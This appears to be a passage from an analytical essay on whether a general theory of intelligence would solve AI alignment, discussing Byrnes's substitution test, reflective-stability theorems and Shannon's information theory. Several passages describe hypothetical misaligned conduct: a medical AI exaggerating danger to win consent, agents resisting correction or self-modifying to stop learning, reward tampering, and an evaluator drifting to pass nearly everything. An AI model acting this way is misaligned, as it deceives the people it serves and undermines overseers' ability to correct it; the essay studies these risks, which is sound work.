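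If these critics are right, a theory of intelligence would at least rule out some combinations of mind and goal, or make them unlikely, but the remaining goals would not necessarily be good. The philosopher Nick Land goes much further than Taylor and thinks that advanced minds tend to value intelligence itself. A recent defender of Land's view says that it doesn't guarantee human survival. If Land were right, a theory of intelligence would show what a superintelligence wants, but people might not like the answer. Taylor herself rejects the idea that all goals converge, and notes that standard theories of ideal agents don't specify the utility function.

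Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that orthogonality doesn't apply to LLMs, because they learn values along with knowledge from human text and need those values to pick out what is relevant from an enormous number of possibilities. This is a plausible account of why LLMs usually interpret requests sensibly. But people with bad values wrote some of that text, and further training can change whose values a model reflects. According to the survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), training a model to write insecure code can, under some conditions, make it behave badly in other ways too. This training presumably leaves the model's knowledge, including its knowledge of human values, about the same.

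### Byrnes's substitution test

Byrnes proposed a way to check how much a theory of intelligence would help alignment before anybody has one. Mayer hopes to discover how an intelligent system should build and store its world model. Byrnes suggested that he assume the world model is a Bayes net, OpenCog's AtomSpace or Soar's memory, then spend as long as he liked looking for anything that makes alignment easier. Byrnes guessed that people would find "very little". The test is safe because these formats are already public and studying them won't help anyone build AGI.

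A Bayes net is a diagram of variables, such as "it rained" and "the grass is wet", with the probability of each one given those that influence it. Suppose a medical AI uses one in which every entry has a correct English label, which is more than Byrnes would expect. The net gives a 0.6 probability that a patient will agree to an operation if the AI explains the evidence fairly, and 0.9 if it exaggerates the danger of waiting. If the AI aims at agreement, it will exaggerate. Its engineers can read both numbers, so they have a better chance of catching it. But nothing about Bayes nets marks one action as advice and the other as manipulation, and the same would be true if the AI used Soar.

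Byrnes may have been a little too pessimistic about his own example. Tom Everitt and other researchers have extended Bayes nets with nodes for an agent's decisions and rewards, and use the diagrams to work out when an agent has an incentive to tamper with its reward. This helps with alignment, but as we would expect from the robots, the researchers had to put the reward into the diagram and decide which incentives were bad.

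Byrnes compared Mayer's hope to that of someone who doesn't understand string theory but expects that understanding it would show them a way to build a perpetual motion machine. Physicists can rule out such a machine from the conservation of energy without knowing the details of string theory. Byrnes thought equally general difficulties would defeat any plan to guarantee that an AGI won't manipulate people, whatever format its world model uses.

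The analogy is too strong, because physicists have tested the conservation of energy for well over a century, while the case that alignment has general difficulties rests mostly on informal arguments. The analogy works well against the idea that a data format will solve alignment, but less well against a theory that also explains where an AI's goals come from, since nobody has shown that such a theory would be useless.

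The medicine robot shows why Mayer's idea of limiting how far ahead an AI searches is attractive and how it can fail. If the dealer's reward is 2 and the clinic's is 1, a robot that looks only three steps ahead won't see the dealer and will go to the clinic. But if the dealer were two steps away and the clinic four, the same limit would guarantee that the medicine went to the dealer. To set the limit safely, the engineer has to know which destination is bad and how far away it is.

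Mayer suggested keeping human psychology out of an AI's thinking by finding the fewest concepts it needs for its task and blocking the rest. Byrnes answered that manipulating people is useful for almost everything. For instance, the best way to design a better solar cell may include persuading people to pay for more experiments. A search for useful concepts would therefore tend to keep the dangerous ones.

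Mayer's most interesting reply was about the order in which people learn things. He thought starting with a particular alignment problem was like starting to learn about computers by studying a modern memory chip. Someone who begins with logic gates will later find the chip easy to understand. He likewise expected that learning how to build a world model of Minecraft would help a lot with the off-switch problem, though it wouldn't by itself provide the answer. He said his own work had already made a couple of approaches to alignment seem obvious.

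Byrnes's test can't refute this, since a person who discovers a theory may learn more than the theory itself contains. But the test shows that alignment doesn't follow logically from a theory of intelligence, so researchers can only hope that such a theory would be enough. As Byrnes had warned, even a theory that helped alignment researchers could make the world less safe by helping people build AGI.

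### Laws that link training to goals

A good objection to the argument about the two robots is that a theory covering every case can still distinguish between them once somebody adds the right facts. Newton's laws hold for bridges that stand and for bridges that collapse, yet engineers use them to tell which design will stand. They can do this because the laws contain quantities, such as load and force, that they can measure in a particular bridge.

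An engineer can use a theory of planning to tell the robots apart in the same way by looking up their rewards. This is easy when programmers have written the rewards down. Nobody knows where to look for rewards in an LLM, or whether it contains anything so clearly defined.

A better theory might include laws about which goals each kind of training produces in an agent. Developers know how they trained each model, so they could use these laws to predict which models would turn out aligned. Richard Ngo's option, in which researchers use an understanding of intelligence to align AI that companies have built without it, also requires this kind of theory.

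Possible pieces of such a law include Byrnes's account of how a reward creates a desire, Heylighen's claim that models absorb values from text, and the effect of insecure code, which researchers came across in an experiment rather than deriving from a theory. None of these is precise enough for a developer to calculate what goals a new model will have.

Nate Soares has long said that the hard part of alignment is getting a powerful mind to pursue anything at all in a stable way, and that choosing what it should pursue is a smaller part. He expects the first AGIs to have many conflicting tendencies and no clear place for a goal. *MIRI's Approach* illustrates the difficulty with a hypothetical computer the size of Jupiter, connected to the internet and some robotic factories, whose only task is to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. Nobody would know how to write the program,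 even with that much computing power and such a simple goal.

If Soares is right, a theory that explained how to aim a mind at a chosen goal would come close to solving alignment. A theory like AIXI wouldn't be enough, because AIXI maximises a signal it receives, and it isn't obvious how to make it pursue something in the world, such as diamonds, rather than the signal. So the argument that a theory of intelligence would be enough for alignment is plausible only if the theory covers goals as well as abilities.

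### Keeping a goal through change

Even an AI with the right goals may later rewrite itself or build a successor. Reflective stability means an agent keeps its goals through such changes. On this problem, a theory of intelligence has produced theorems.

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) compared three ways an agent could judge a change to itself. Suppose the robot heading to the dealer finds that it can replace its reward rule with one that gives a reward of 1 at every step, whatever happens. It would then have no reason to go anywhere, so assume it would stay where it was.

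| Type of agent | How it judges the change | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the goals it would have afterwards | Makes the change, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 is more than 1.31 |
| Ignorant | By its present goals, assuming that it would act as before | Might do either, because it expects 1.31 both ways |
| Realistic | By its present goals, foreseeing how it would act | Refuses, because 0 is less than 1.31 |

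Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent makes only changes that are harmless by its original goals. Roughly, an optimal agent doesn't make mistakes, and choosing a change that would make it act worse by those goals would itself be a mistake.

The theorem gives designers a valuable way to make an agent keep its goals, but it applies equally to the robot bound for the clinic and the robot bound for the dealer. The proof takes the original goals as given, so designers have strong reason to worry about which goals they choose. If they get the goals wrong, a realistic agent will resist correction. If they meant the agent to go on learning what people value, it may modify itself to stop learning.

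Bostrom pointed out an exception, which is that an agent may have reason to change its goals if others can see them. For example, an AI that nobody trusts to keep a bargain might give itself the final goal of keeping its promises. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes environments in which an agent would change its own goals. It uses them as counterexamples to a strong form of orthogonality, the claim that nearly any goal can go with nearly any level of intelligence in every environment.

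Another difficulty is that Everitt and colleagues assumed the agent knows what each change will do. In MIRI's *New report* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares observe that an agent can't predict in detail what a cleverer successor will do, because an agent that could would be just as clever itself. It has to trust the successor for more abstract reasons. They studied agents that rely on formal proofs, but these agents are limited by Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Under this theorem, if a proof system can prove that a statement is true if the system can prove it, then the system can already prove the statement. An agent that trusted every proof by a successor using the same system could therefore prove anything, including falsehoods.

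Agents that reason with probabilities may avoid this obstacle. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some basic results for such agents. But *Seeking Collaborators* warns that one set of mathematical tools for these results lets an agent foresee the output of any computation, including its own. An agent with that ability can easily trust another, because it knows in advance everything the other will do.

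LLMs are even further from these ideal agents. The survey of recursive self-improvement finds that the theorems hold only under idealised conditions, and that nobody knows whether LLM-based systems keep their goals when, over long periods, they revise the process that improves them. The main experiments it compares are short. In one, a coding agent edited itself 15 times, and in another, a system went through two cycles of training. But when researchers let an agent's skills and its evaluator change together without fixed reference points, one measure of report quality ended up passing nearly everything. The standard drifted without any system having to weigh up its goals and decide to change them, and the theorems about rational choice don't cover that kind of failure.

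The critic of brain emulation doubts that alignment research can avoid asking how intelligence works, because of reflective stability. On this view, people who don't understand what keeps values stable don't understand what values are. Suppose an AI wants to make water and then discovers there are two kinds, ordinary and heavy. It might make only one kind, make some of each, or waste effort switching between them. Its choice depends on how it reflects, so its goal wasn't fully settled before the discovery.

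Byrnes replied that this is too much to ask. Each generation hands the world to its children without a theory of how their values will develop, and hopes they will be decent people who can solve their own problems. He thinks an AI with a good disposition would be enough. The critic answered that children have human values because they are human, whereas someone who builds a new kind of mind can't assume it will have them.

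The critic is more convincing here, since Byrnes himself worries that learning would make an AI lose a desire its designers gave it. But the critic's argument shows at most that alignment needs part of a theory of intelligence. People could know which goals last and still choose a bad one, or not know how to give a machine a good one.

### What Shannon's theory contained

General theories have sometimes solved a practical problem almost completely. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon published a theory of communication that applies to telegraphs, telephones, radio and anything else that carries a message. One problem it addresses is how to send a message through a noisy line without errors.

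Suppose a line carries ones and zeros and flips 11% of them at random. An engineer could send each digit three times and let the receiver take the majority. This cuts errors to about 3.4%, but the message takes three times as long. Sending each digit five times cuts errors to about 1.1% and takes five times as long. It looks as if nearly perfect accuracy would require sending almost nothing. Shannon proved that this is wrong. A line that flips a fraction p of its digits has a capacity of

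C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

useful digits for each digit sent. If p is 0.11, C is about 0.5. With a clever enough code, engineers can make errors as rare as they like while sending at any rate below one useful digit for every two sent. Above that rate, no code can do it.

Shannon's theory established the maximum rate at which data can be sent reliably over a noisy channel, which gave engineers a target to measure their codes against. But it didn't supply the codes. His colleague Richard Hamming was already working on an error-correcting code of his own, and engineers didn't find practical codes that came close to Shannon's limit until the 1990s.

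Information theory could help engineers because it included the quantity they needed to control, the probability that the received message would differ from the one sent. They could also measure this probability by sending a known message and counting the errors.

Shannon deliberately left the meaning of messages out of his theory of communication. The theory therefore applies equally to a doctor's honest advice and a swindler's email, and nobody can use it to tell them apart. It solved error correction but doesn't help with lying, even though people also use messages to lie.

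*MIRI's Approach* gives a similar example in favour of theory. Without probability theory, AI researchers might have got quite far with improvised methods, but found it harder to design reliable algorithms because they couldn't have proved limits on the algorithms' errors. MIRI's researchers think that equally large pieces of theory are still missing. Perhaps they are, but probability theory helped with errors because it can express them, so a missing theory would have to express aims to help with alignment.

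### Which alignment questions qualify

For a general theory to yield a special case, it must include the property engineers want as one of its quantities, and engineers must be able to measure or set that quantity in the machines they actually have. Some alignment questions meet these conditions better than others.

| Question | Does a theory of intelligence contain the answer? | Can engineers measure or set it? |
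|---|---|---|
| Will a capable agent resist being switched off? | Yes, for agents that plan towards a goal | Partly, by testing agents in simulated situations |
| Will an agent keep its goals as it changes itself? | Yes, for ideal agents | Not yet for LLMs, whose goals nobody can read reliably |
| Does an AI believe what it is saying? | It could, if the theory defines belief | Partly, with probes |
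| What will a given kind of training make an AI want? | Only if the theory includes laws that link training to goals | They can set the training but only roughly check the result |
| What should an AI want? | No | They can ask people, who disagree |

Resistance to being switched off comes closest to meeting both conditions. Theorists predicted it from the general logic of planning, and developers can test for it. On the payoff test, orthogonality and instrumental convergence get a (c) because researchers use them to state what could go wrong. The theorem on self-modification also gets a (c) because the 2026 survey uses it to describe what remains unknown about LLMs. Nobody has turned any of these results into a method for making an AI safe.

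A new theory could probably help most by predicting what goals an AI acquires in training. Developers already control the data and the rewards, so they could use a reliable law immediately. It would have to describe the messy networks that companies train, in which goals and knowledge may not be separable. People would also need a way to check its predictions about goals that an AI might hide.

No theory of intelligence alone would determine what an AI should want. Engineers who knew everything about planning would still have to decide that their robot should take medicine to a clinic. Studying people might help answer that question, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that someone would still have to supply assumptions about which of people's choices were mistakes.
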